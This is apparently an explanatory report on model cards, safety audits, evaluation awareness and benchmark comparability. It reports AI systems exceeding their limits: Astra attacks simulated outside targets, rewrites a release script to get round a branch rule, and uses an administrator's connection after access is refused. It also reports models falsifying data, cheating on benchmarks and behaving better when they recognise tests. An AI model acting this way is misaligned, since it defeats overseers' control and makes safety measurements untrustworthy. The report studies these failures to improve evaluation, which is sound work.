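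Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The audit for Mythos Preview covered about 30 metrics and 2,300 sessions, according to *Overview*, from the same unofficial summary. Audit results also support some of the most prominent claims in 2026 system cards, such as Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 is its "most aligned model to date" on this measure.

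An overall audit score can combine changes in opposite directions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5. It was somewhat more likely to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify, but less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Someone worried about malicious users would therefore interpret the overall score differently from someone worried about unreliable work.

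Audits can also show which circumstances affect a model's behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a version of Petri to give Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the exercise to attack simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the institute ruled it out more explicitly.

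Neither figure estimates how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the institute designed the exercises to provoke it. Audit scores are better suited to comparing models, but only if the auditor, judge and scenarios stay the same. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, which widened coverage but made new totals harder to compare with old ones. Later that year, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer would control the tool.

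### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seriously threatens all of these numbers. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Testers measure awareness in different ways, but three sets of results from late 2026 all show it increasing.

| Test | Sign of awareness | Newer model | Earlier model |
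|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's deception tests | Mentioned in the model's written reasoning | Astra: 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Mentioned in the model's written reasoning | Astra: 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Anthropic's behavioural audit | Internal signals linked to a choice the model made | Mythos 5.2: 43% | Mythos 5.1: 35% |

Apollo, an outside group that tests models for deception, also found that awareness rose to 50.6% when Astra reasoned for longer. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and because Apollo had only three days to test.

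The figures for Anthropic's audit come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a good objection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of the tests, the audit will report a rate of about 6.6%. A reader who knows only the 6.6% and the 43% cannot calculate the 10%.

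The effect seems to be growing. Anthropic had found only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5, although that model could largely tell tests from real use. In November 2026 peralice began a task with one sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The results come from one test environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. But the drop is large, and the method is simple enough for any developer to repeat on its own tests.

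Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the cybersecurity exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed that they were fake, the 12% figure would exaggerate the danger. The institute had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card, but it noted that other companies' models had caused real security incidents after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated. A model that is careless in tests because it thinks nothing is at stake may therefore also be careless in real settings that it mistakes for tests.

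Testers can partly address models' awareness of being tested in two ways. They can make tests more realistic, as Petri's third version does with an add-on that uses the model's real instructions and surrounding software. They can also exclude the tests that the model recognised and check whether the result still holds. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

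### Training towards the test

A developer can raise a safety score by training the model on material that resembles the test. This sometimes makes the model safer in general and sometimes only teaches it to do well on that test. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) concedes that open reporting of scores will not stop people from training on test questions.

OpenAI's results on prompt injection show how much the choice of attacks can matter. OpenAI both trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In those tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. Gray Swan, a company that develops attacks to test AI systems, tried a different set of 1,810 attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

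Repeated attempts explain part of the gap, since a 0.21% failure rate per attempt would give about a 3% chance of at least one failure in 15 independent attempts. The rest could be because Astra had learned GPT-Red's attack patterns, or just because Gray Swan's attacks were harder. Either way, the outside figure is a safer guide for a customer, and it still shows a large improvement.

OpenAI takes some precautions against this problem. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that it had kept out of training. It also built some alignment tests only after training had finished. In one of these, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and it fails the test if it looks for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 64% of the time and Astra 19%. Since Astra could not have trained on that test, the result is better evidence of a general improvement.

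The selection of test questions can favour a new model even if it was never trained on them. OpenAI builds its main tests of forbidden content from cases that its existing models handled badly, and its jailbreak prompts from attacks designed to beat past models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 5% of requests, and their failures are independent. If testers keep only the requests that the old model failed, the new model will pass about 95% of them and seem much safer, although both models fail equally often overall. OpenAI warns that earlier models can be expected to score low on its jailbreak test for this reason. New prompts chosen without reference to either model would give a fairer comparison.

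### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, cites meta-analyses in which many widely used safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Testers can check for this by scoring many models on both a safety benchmark and ordinary capability tests. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the safety benchmark adds little information.

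Factual accuracy is an example. OpenAI's hub counted two quizzes, one on general facts and one on facts about people, among its safety evaluations. A model that knows more will usually do better on them even if its developer did nothing to improve safety. Fewer false answers still benefit users, but a higher score doesn't show that the model is more honest about what it doesn't know, and it is irrelevant to whether the model would help an attacker.

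It helps to report correct, incorrect and declined answers separately. On factual questions without internet access, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Reporting only the share of correct answers would have shown the improvement but hidden the increase in incorrect answers, which may matter more to a user who acts on whatever the model says.

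### Perfect scores on narrow tests

A test can also measure one behaviour accurately and still miss most of the property it is named after. In OpenAI's test of respect for restrictions, a second model blocks a risky command, and the tested model fails if it retries something similar or finds a way round the block. Astra never failed this test, but in the simulated coding tasks it rewrote a release script to make an exception to a rule that allowed software releases only from an approved branch of the code. In another task, after a system refused it access, Astra used an administrator's connection to change the database directly.

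Serious cases like these were rare, but they involved the property the perfect score was supposed to measure. The test with "access denied" messages, which covers much the same property, gave a 19% failure rate. A card with a single field for "respects restrictions" could truthfully contain 0% or 19%, depending on which test result the developer entered.

Tests of forbidden content have a similar weakness when they use single messages. In conversations about self-harm or violence, the user's intent may not be clear from any one message, so a model has to detect the pattern over many turns. OpenAI now tests for this with long simulated conversations. By the time it released GPT-5, its recent models had almost perfect scores on its standard test of forbidden content, and OpenAI said the test no longer gave a useful signal of small improvements. Attacks also lower safety scores, and all 39 models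 that MLCommons tested did worse under jailbreak attack than in ordinary safety testing.

### Which fields software can fill in

Software can already fill in most of the measurement fields, but people still have to decide what the measurements should cover and whether they are good enough.

| Card field | What software can do now | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Version, date, model type | Copy them from training records | Decide which details to withhold |
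| Training emissions | Estimate them during training | Check the method |
| Benchmark scores, including results by group | Run the tests and update the scores | Choose the tests; label the groups |
| Refusal and jailbreak rates | Run the attacks and grade the replies | Measure the grader's errors; find new attacks |
| Behaviour in audits | Generate and score scenarios | Read transcripts; test the effect of evaluation awareness |
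| Known limitations | List the tests and groups with poor results | Identify what nobody tested |
| Intended and prohibited uses | Draft the wording | Choose the uses and enforce the limits |
| Level of risk and reasons for release | Collect the evidence | Make the judgement and answer for it |

The rows for refusals and audits are the most likely to mislead, because a pipeline can keep updating the scores while the attacks become outdated and the model gets better at recognising the scenarios. A developer that automates these tests should publish the grader's two error rates and the date of the newest attacks beside each score.

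## Can scores from different reports be collected and compared by machine?

Software can easily collect thousands of scores into one table if they are in machine-readable fields, but the scores may not be comparable. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different harnesses, the software that puts a benchmark's questions to a model and marks the answers.

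### Why the same benchmark gives different scores

Two scores with the same benchmark name can differ for many reasons besides the models' ability. Batzner and colleagues found some of these reasons by rerunning three models on 14 benchmarks and comparing their results with the official ones, question by question.

- Model version and hosting. "GPT-4o" covers several dated releases, and two companies may run the same open-weight model with different software. In one official set of results, the Pythia models scored zero because their answers had come back empty. The rerun produced real answers and low scores above zero.
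- Subset of questions. On one benchmark, the rerun followed the official recipe but selected entirely different examples, because the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order.
- Prompt. Testers often include worked examples in the prompt, and the number varies. The published results for OLMo 2, an open model, used anything from none to 15.
- Tools. OpenAI warned readers not to compare GPT-5's scores with tools on AIME, a mathematics contest, directly with those of models without tools, as the essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out. The program that runs an agent matters too. On one test, switching programs substantially raised the accuracy of one Claude model and lowered that of another.
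- Reasoning effort. Many models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. A limit on output length may cut a model off before it reaches an answer.
- Scoring rule. Testers may use different formulas under the same name.

Perplexity shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a number. Engineers who compress a model to make it cheaper to run often use perplexity to check for damage. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

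perplexity = e^(L/N)

L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the text's length, which some programs measure in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, with the same L, Batzner and colleagues report 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. An engineer who took the per-token figure from a paper and measured a compressed model with a program that counts words might conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, even if it had changed nothing.

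### Tracing one score through five levels

Leaderboards usually store a model's name, a benchmark's name and a score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public database that instead gives each score a path of up to five levels. They built it with the EvalEval Coalition, a research group that also runs Every Eval Ever, after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who run or use evaluations. One of their examples is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH.

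| Level | What it identifies | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A reader can now see that the traced score of 99.4% is for MATH-500 and comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests other companies' models. Three organisations report scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 98.9% figure also comes from Artificial Analysis. It may differ from the traced score because the system averages a tester's results over different settings before comparing testers.

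### How the database builds a record

Test results enter the database in the Every Eval Ever format, usually one file per run. The file identifies the model, who ran the test, how they accessed the model and their relationship to its developer. It has fields for the generation settings and for an explanation of each metric, including whether a lower score is better, since 0.31 would be a good score on a toxicity test but a poor one on a coding test. Contributors can also attach every question and answer.

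Software converts the logs of three widely used harnesses into this format, and contributors have written converters for various leaderboards. By May 2026, Every Eval Ever held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, drawn from 31 formats. Contributors can leave most fields blank so that the collection can include older results whose settings nobody recorded. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both. Automatic checks confirm that a file has the right form but cannot confirm that the score is correct.

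A second tool, Auto-BenchmarkCards, writes descriptions of benchmarks. It gathers text from papers and online repositories, and a language model uses this text to describe the benchmark's purpose, data, scoring and limitations. The tool then checks the description against its sources, which can catch false statements but does not establish whether the description leaves out something important.

The database also has to treat "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model. The software first looks for an exact match in a list of known names. If there is none, it ignores capitals and punctuation, and then tries removing a few known suffixes. It keeps any name it still cannot match and marks it for human review.

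Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names by hand. The software was right about 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent, it would identify all three correctly for only about 66% of results. The real share could be higher because the sample gave rare names the same weight as common ones.

Mistakes in matching can create false disagreements. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the database lists scores for Llama 3.2 of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes and the example does not specify one, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

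The system then computes four signals:

| Signal | Question for the reader | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record include the settings needed to rerun the test? | Flags a result if any required setting is missing |
| Completeness | How much of the benchmark's documentation is filled in? | Averages 28 fields, with part marks for some |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Labels it as the developer's, an outsider's or a joint result |
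| Comparability | Do different reports agree? | Flags a gap of more than 5% of the metric's scale |

GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 differ by 14.2 points on a 100-point scale (98.9 − 84.7), so the system flags the gap. Where the records include the settings, it also lists any that differed. It does not combine the signals into a grade. A simplified view gives policymakers the same information in sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

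### The June 2026 audit

Reuel and colleagues applied these signals to 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. None of their main percentages is a share of all 101,955 results.

| Finding | What they counted |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one setting needed for a rerun | 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Median benchmark documentation is 10.7% complete | 635 benchmarks, each scored on 28 fields |
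| 98.2% have a single reporting party | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| 51.9% have scores more than 5% apart | 94 of 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

#### Missing settings

For most tests, the audit required only two settings, the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations, and the temperature was missing from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the audit also required the test plan and the limits on the run, but no record included either.

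The audit found 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the lack of settings is more severe in developers' own reporting.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a setting missing from the database may appear in a PDF. Someone copying a score from a system card table can easily leave out the footnote about temperature, whereas settings in a harness log can be imported automatically. The rate of 0.0% across 180 pairs may therefore reflect how the scores were collected as much as what developers published.

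Some of the flagged results may not have needed the missing settings. On some multiple-choice tests, the harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. The model generates no text, so temperature and output length are irrelevant. The EvalEval Coalition has since exempted such tests from these two requirements, according to its *How the four signals are computed*. The system now checks up to eight items, including the harness version, the choice of test questions and the reasoning budget.

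In November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* found that 78% of 134,652 combinations had at least one undisclosed item. The definition and the collection had both changed since the earlier figure of 96.5%, so the fall is not evidence that reporting improved.

Passing the June check also did not guarantee that anyone could repeat the test, because the check did not require the prompt, the hardware or the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

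#### Benchmark documentation

A completeness score of 10.7% means that three of the 28 fields are filled in. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically written description, which largely explains the low median. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, the 64 with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. A benchmark with a thorough published paper could therefore score about 11% if the tool had not yet written its description, or if the software had failed to match the description to the benchmark by name.

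The median is a fair measure of what users of the database will find, but not of how well researchers document their benchmarks. Completeness also doesn't guarantee rigour, and Reuel and colleagues warn that developers might present a high score as evidence of quality.

#### Disagreement between testers

In November, 92% of the combinations in the database came from outsiders, so the finding that 98.2% of pairs have a single reporting party does not mean that developers are the only source for most scores.

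In the June audit, scores that only the developer had reported made up 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure may be too low, because the database can easily miss tests that a company runs privately and describes only in a system card. It also depends on how the researchers categorised the benchmarks. A language model first sorted them by name alone, and it put JudgeBench, a test of how well models grade answers, under law. People later corrected that and several other mistakes.

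About 900 pairs had results from more than one party, and the rate of disagreement across all of them was 7.2%. The rate was 51.9% among the 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. The difference suggests that the system could not directly compare scores for most of the 900 pairs. The higher figure is therefore more relevant to someone comparing two scores, but it is based on a very small part of the database, and probably on unusually popular models and benchmarks.

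The 5% rule also does not account for sampling error. If two testers each draw 100 questions from a large pool and the model's true accuracy is 70%, their scores will differ by more than five points about 40% of the time by chance. With 10,000 questions each, a three-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the system would not flag it. The rule compares the highest score with the lowest, so a flag also becomes more likely as more organisations test a model.

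Some gaps are too large to be chance. Three sources report MMLU-Pro scores of 76.4%, 70.4% and 12.0% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Most questions on that test have ten possible answers, so 12% is close to what guessing would score. The low score probably comes from a fault in the set-up or the marking rather than a lack of knowledge, and someone who saw only that score would badly misjudge the model. A flag is a good reason to inspect the records, but the 51.9% does not estimate how many published scores are wrong.

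### Cards that people fill in by hand

EvalCards works differently from Evaluation Cards, despite the similar name. Dhar and colleagues based the framework on a review of 68 papers and included a sample format for briefly summarizing one model's evaluations. They filled in the sample by hand for three models, using published reports, blog posts and documentation.

Some details missing from a results table are public elsewhere. For OLMo 2, the researchers often had to search the cited papers and benchmark websites to find out which metric the developers had used. They also found that OLMo 2's developers had reported safety only as an average of 80.6 across six datasets, so readers could not examine toxicity or bias separately. They found no safety scores for Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0 in the documents they examined.

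Dhar and colleagues also want each report to link to a procedure for challenging its claims, with published deadlines for a response. They have not yet tested whether readers understand or use the cards.

Eval Factsheets, another proposal from 2025, is a structured form for documenting an evaluation and its methods. Reuel and colleagues object that such forms, including EvalCards and the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests, require people to enter information by hand and so duplicate work already done for system cards. This objection is strong when there are 100,000 results to document, but much weaker for the few safety tests that determine whether a company releases a model, because a few extra hours of work matter little there.

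### Adoption so far

Every Eval Ever had grown to about 229,000 results by November 2026. Contributors can now send some of these results to Hugging Face, where each score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the software flags a conflict if the page already has a different score. The software supports four benchmarks so far, none of which is a safety test.

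*How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) announced EvalEval's work with the UK AI Security Institute. A proposal within Drupal, a free system for building websites, would use the Every Eval Ever format for the project's own AI test results. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to specify the configurations they tested but lets them withhold details that could enable misuse.

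The cost of repeating evaluations may encourage wider use of shared results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that repeating the runs in the collection could cost up to $370,000, excluding agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs. Reusing a result saves money only if the record is detailed enough to be trusted, and companies can still withhold the settings for their proprietary models.

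Developers could supply much of the missing detail by publishing a results file with each system card, since their test logs should already contain most of the settings. For a safety test that only one company runs, the file would help readers follow changes from one of its models to the next. Comparing those models with another company's would still require that company to run the same test.

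## Can a language model write the rest of the card?

A results file can supply a card's scores, but most entries in the template are prose. A language model could help with that prose in three ways:

- Rearranging: moving the text of an existing card under standard headings.
- Extracting: finding facts, such as the size of the training data, in a model's paper and files.
- Judging: deciding what a model is suitable for and where it is likely to fail.

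A language model needs only a card's text to rearrange the card. It can extract facts only if the developer has written them down somewhere, and a judgement about limitations may depend on tests that nobody has run.

### Early attempts

In *Unlocking Model Insights*, Singh, Lodwal and colleagues (2023) wrote 20 questions that a card should answer and collected answers from the papers for 25 language models. An expert then checked 100 of ChatGPT-3.5's answers, covering five of the models, and found 25 completely correct, 43 partly correct and 32 wrong. Many seemed to come from memory instead of the papers. ChatGPT-3.5 often gave the training hardware as three V100 chips, whichever model the question was about.

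CardGen, a system that Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, looks up passages before it answers. It works through 31 questions in four steps:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It reads the section headings of the model's paper and README, and picks the sections most likely to help.
3. It guesses the answer from its own knowledge, and search software finds the passages in those sections that most resemble the guess. A guess often works better than the question because its wording is closer to the passage it is meant to find.
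4. The language model answers the question from those passages.

To test the system, Liu and colleagues built CardBench, a collection of 4,829 human-written model cards with their papers and code pages, plus a smaller set of dataset cards. For 50 models, human raters compared the human-written cards with cards that CardGen wrote using seven different language models. On completeness, the Claude 3 Opus cards scored 7.28 and the human-written cards 1.92. On accuracy, the human-written cards scored 6.66, the Claude 3 Opus cards 6.56 and the GPT-3.5 cards 4.51. The eight scores on each measure add up to 36, as they would if the raters had ranked the cards from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The scores therefore show which cards the raters preferred, but not how many errors the cards contained.

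### Rearranging existing cards

The most detailed study so far is *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, which Toma, Grewal and Bezemer published in August 2026. They began with the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 models on Hugging Face. They kept cards in English with at least 1,000 words of description, dropped models adapted from other models, and took one card per organisation. After a final check by hand, 48 cards remained.

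The first system, MCTidy, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to move a card's text into the 2018 template, with two added sections on how to use the model and what hardware it needs. Gemini's instructions are to add no new content, write "Not available" under any heading the card has no information for, and put anything that doesn't fit in a section at the end.

The researchers broke each original card into single facts, typically about 69, and looked for each one in the new version. In the median card, 4.5% of the facts were missing entirely and another 1.6% were partly missing. The worst new version kept only 47.9% of the facts. Some of the missing text was harmless to lose, such as a sentence pointing to another section, but some gave practical tips, such as adding commas to make a speech model pause. Only 1.9% of the subsections contained text that belonged elsewhere.

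MCTidy also added content, despite being instructed not to. The researchers found invented or misread material in 147 of 1,440 subsections (10.2%). The problem was most common in the entries on intended users and ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. MCTidy often listed "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" as users when the original card named only a few of these groups or none. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of the ethics section as though it were the developer's own text. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added general claims about safety practices that weren't in the original card.

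Toma and colleagues consider most of these additions vague and easy to correct. That is fair for a list of users, but an invented safety practice is more serious because readers may rely on it and have no way of knowing that the developer never claimed it.

### Writing a card from a model's files

For the second system, MCGenie, the researchers removed the 48 cards and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each model's other files, such as configuration files and code, along with the model's paper if there was one. They told Gemini to cite a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain the answer.

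A jury of language models then checked each subsection against the files and found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54.17%). The other 22 each had one to three incorrect subsections.

About 60% of the errors were statements that didn't match the cited source, often a wrong dataset size or training setting. Another 23% were guesses. For example, MCGenie inferred from one model's name that the model specialised in a particular language. Some errors came from the files themselves. For OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the card listed 80 audio frequency channels and cited the paper, but the model's configuration file lists 128.

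The 54% may be too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cards and was also one of the jurors, and nobody checked the verdicts by hand. The jurors were given only the files that a card cited, so they could have missed a contradiction in another file. About a third of the subsections contained only "Insufficient information", which leaves little to get wrong. (The human-written cards had gaps in about as many places.) On the other hand, the jury marked two citations as faulty only because the researchers had removed or shortened the cited files.

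### Similarity is not accuracy

The generated cards had a mean similarity of about 0.9 to the human-written ones. To calculate this, software converts each card into a list of numbers that represents its content, and then compares the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when two texts cover the same subject in similar terms. It can be high even when an important fact is wrong. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a language model named the wrong test dataset for a translation model, and its answer still scored 0.795 on a related measure. Two empty entries also get a high score. In the August study, some of the highest similarity scores were for subsections that were blank in most of the cards.

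The problem is clearer in an experiment where the researchers removed the papers for the 26 models that had them and generated the cards again.

| Subsection | Blank with all files (48 cards) | Blank without the paper (26 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measures | 31% | 81% |
| Evaluation datasets | 35% | 88% |
| Results for single factors | 42% | 88% |
| Ethical considerations | 31% | 69% |
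| Recommendations | 23% | 77% |

The middle column includes 22 models that never had a paper, so the table probably understates how much the papers contributed. Cards written without the papers lost most of their evaluation content, but their median similarity to the versions written with the papers was still 0.91. A similarity score of about 0.9 is therefore no evidence that a generated card contains the test results a reader needs.

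The paper mattered so much because it is usually the only place where a developer explains the tests and the reasons for them. A configuration file records how many layers a model has but not how often it fails. Removing the configuration files or the tokenizer files, which specify how the model splits up text, lowered similarity only to about 0.95.

The choice of models also makes the result look better. More than half of the 48 had papers, and every model's developers had already written at least 1,000 words about it. A generator would be most useful for the hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face with no card, whose developers are less likely to have written anything else. The original cards may also have been in Gemini's training data, since they belong to some of the most popular models on the site. Toma and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent models in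 general.

### Missing facts in longer tests

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on a much larger collection, published in April. It contains 2,541 models and datasets, each with a paper, a code page and a Hugging Face page. The language models had to write a card from the paper alone.

The reference cards used for comparison were also largely machine-written. Three small language models drafted each one from all the sources, and a larger model checked and merged the drafts. Two doctoral students rated a sample of 100 and found the merged cards clearly better than an unedited draft. Other language models then rated the quality of the test cards from 1 to 5. Completeness is the share of fields filled in on the reference card that the new card also filled in, whether or not the entries agree.

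| Language model | Quality of model cards | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 78.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 21.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.94 | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.38 | 49.2% |

GPT-5-Mini wrote good entries but left out most of the fields. Even the best model, a Qwen model, omitted about 21% of them. Its lead may be partly an artefact, because it had also selected the evidence for the reference cards and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges.

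Measures of shared wording were misleading guides to quality. On dataset cards, Mistral-Small-24B's output overlapped most with the reference text, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to copying, but its quality score was among the lowest.

Giving the Qwen model the code page and Hugging Face page as well as the paper hardly changed the human ratings. The researchers conclude that the model missed facts because they were scattered through long documents, rather than because it lacked sources. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because it compared quality ratings, not the share of fields filled in. The researchers recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review.

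### Borrowing from similar models

When a paper does not discuss a model's limitations, a generator can leave the entry blank or make an informed guess. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026), also published in April by an overlapping team, describes a system that guesses. The team collected 123,013 model cards and built a human-annotated benchmark of 600 model cards and 600 dataset cards.

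The system first asks a question about the paper, then asks more specific questions about whatever is still missing, for up to ten rounds. It fills the remaining gaps from the cards of up to ten similar models. Its rules allow it to infer intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations from these cards, but not facts specific to one model, such as its developer.

Average ratings from 1 to 5 depended heavily on who gave them:

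| Rater | Model cards: AdaQE-CG | Model cards: people | Dataset cards: AdaQE-CG | Dataset cards: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.33 | 4.29 | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.46 | 4.33 | 4.48 | 4.31 |
| First group of students | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.34 | 3.59 |
| Second group of students | 3.32 | 3.50 | 2.74 | 3.70 |

Both language models rated the generated cards higher than the human-written ones, while both groups of people rated them lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated cards it had written. The paper's headline claim, that the system surpasses human-written dataset cards, holds only for the language models' ratings.

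A limitation copied from another model's card may be a sensible warning, but it is not a finding about the model. If someone retrained a chatbot to remove its refusals, it would still closely match the original in a search for similar models, so the generator could copy the original's safeguards into the retrained model's card. The rule against copying facts particular to one model is also unreliable. In a sample card for a coding model, AdaQE-CG lists the licence as MIT and marks that entry as completed from other cards. MIT may be correct, but a company can't establish its legal rights to one model by reading the licences of others. Readers can at least use the mark to see which entries to check.

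### What a better language model would fix

None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026. Toma and colleagues used two Gemini models from 2025, AdaQE-CG runs on a small, cheap model, and the largest models from the leading American companies in the *MetaGAI* tests were GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model such as GPT-6 Astra would probably copy figures more accurately and miss fewer facts in a long paper, so the published error rates are a poor guide to what a developer could achieve today.

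A better model still could not report the result of a test that nobody ran. If a developer never measured how often jailbreaks succeed against a model, the correct rate is not in the paper or the code, and any figure in the card would be invented. Software can produce new results by running automated safety tests, but not just by reading documents. Liu and colleagues also warn that papers may overstate what a model can do, and that a generated card could repeat those claims.

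In the August study, this limit mattered for caveats, which were blank in 12 of the generated cards but only 3 of the human-written ones. Developers seem to know about weaknesses that they mention in a card but nowhere else. MCGenie did better with technical details, and often found ones that the human authors had left out. The entry on how the developer had prepared the evaluation data was blank in 36 of the human-written cards but only 20 of the generated ones.

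### Fluent text and honest blanks

Readers can see when an entry is blank, but a confident paragraph may keep them from noticing that information is missing. Software engineers have the same problem with generated manuals. *Context-as-AI-Service* (2026) describes such text as "locally plausible, yet globally wrong", because a description can fit the file it covers and still conflict with code elsewhere. *Reversa* (2026) cites experiments by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed language models' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do so. Although the experiments concern code rather than safety, they support leaving an entry blank instead of guessing.

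It helps to require a model to write "Not available" when information is missing and to cite a source for each claim, but neither rule is enough. MCGenie had to follow both and still produced unsupported guesses, and most of its errors included a citation. Citations help mainly because readers can open the source and find the mistake.

"Not available" can mean that the developer didn't run the test, ran it but withheld the result, or published the result somewhere the generator didn't search. These have very different implications for safety, and usually only the developer knows which is true. A generated card should therefore list the files the generator searched, and the developer should replace each important blank with "not tested" or "not disclosed" where applicable.

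### Prompting the developer instead

DocML takes the opposite approach and leaves the writing to people. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an add-on for computational notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. A panel beside the code shows the sections of a model card, with a short explanation and links to good examples. DocML also connects sections of the card to the relevant code and warns the author about empty sections before exporting the card.

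Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people, half of whom had the tool. Each person received a notebook and a poor model card, then spent about 20 minutes choosing and documenting a model and another 20 minutes building a new one and updating the card. Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity as inputs, while none of the eight without it did.

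This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the tool had no effect and three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would be in the DocML group by chance 10% of the time. Because of a technical fault, one of the three could use DocML only at the end of the second task. Everyone had just heard about model cards, so the study can't show whether the panel would remind people in an ordinary week or whether they would learn to ignore it.

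DocML did not help people find the three inconsistencies that researchers had planted between the card and the notebook. The eight people with the tool fixed 9 of a possible 24, and the eight without it fixed 10. A language model may be more useful for finding such mistakes than for writing the card, since comparing a card with the files of the model it documents requires no judgement about ethics or suitable uses, and a person can check each reported discrepancy.

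## How can an outsider check that a card is accurate?

Comparing a card with the model's own files can expose contradictions, but the developer wrote both. Someone who wants independent evidence has four separate things to check:

- The developer ran the test as described.
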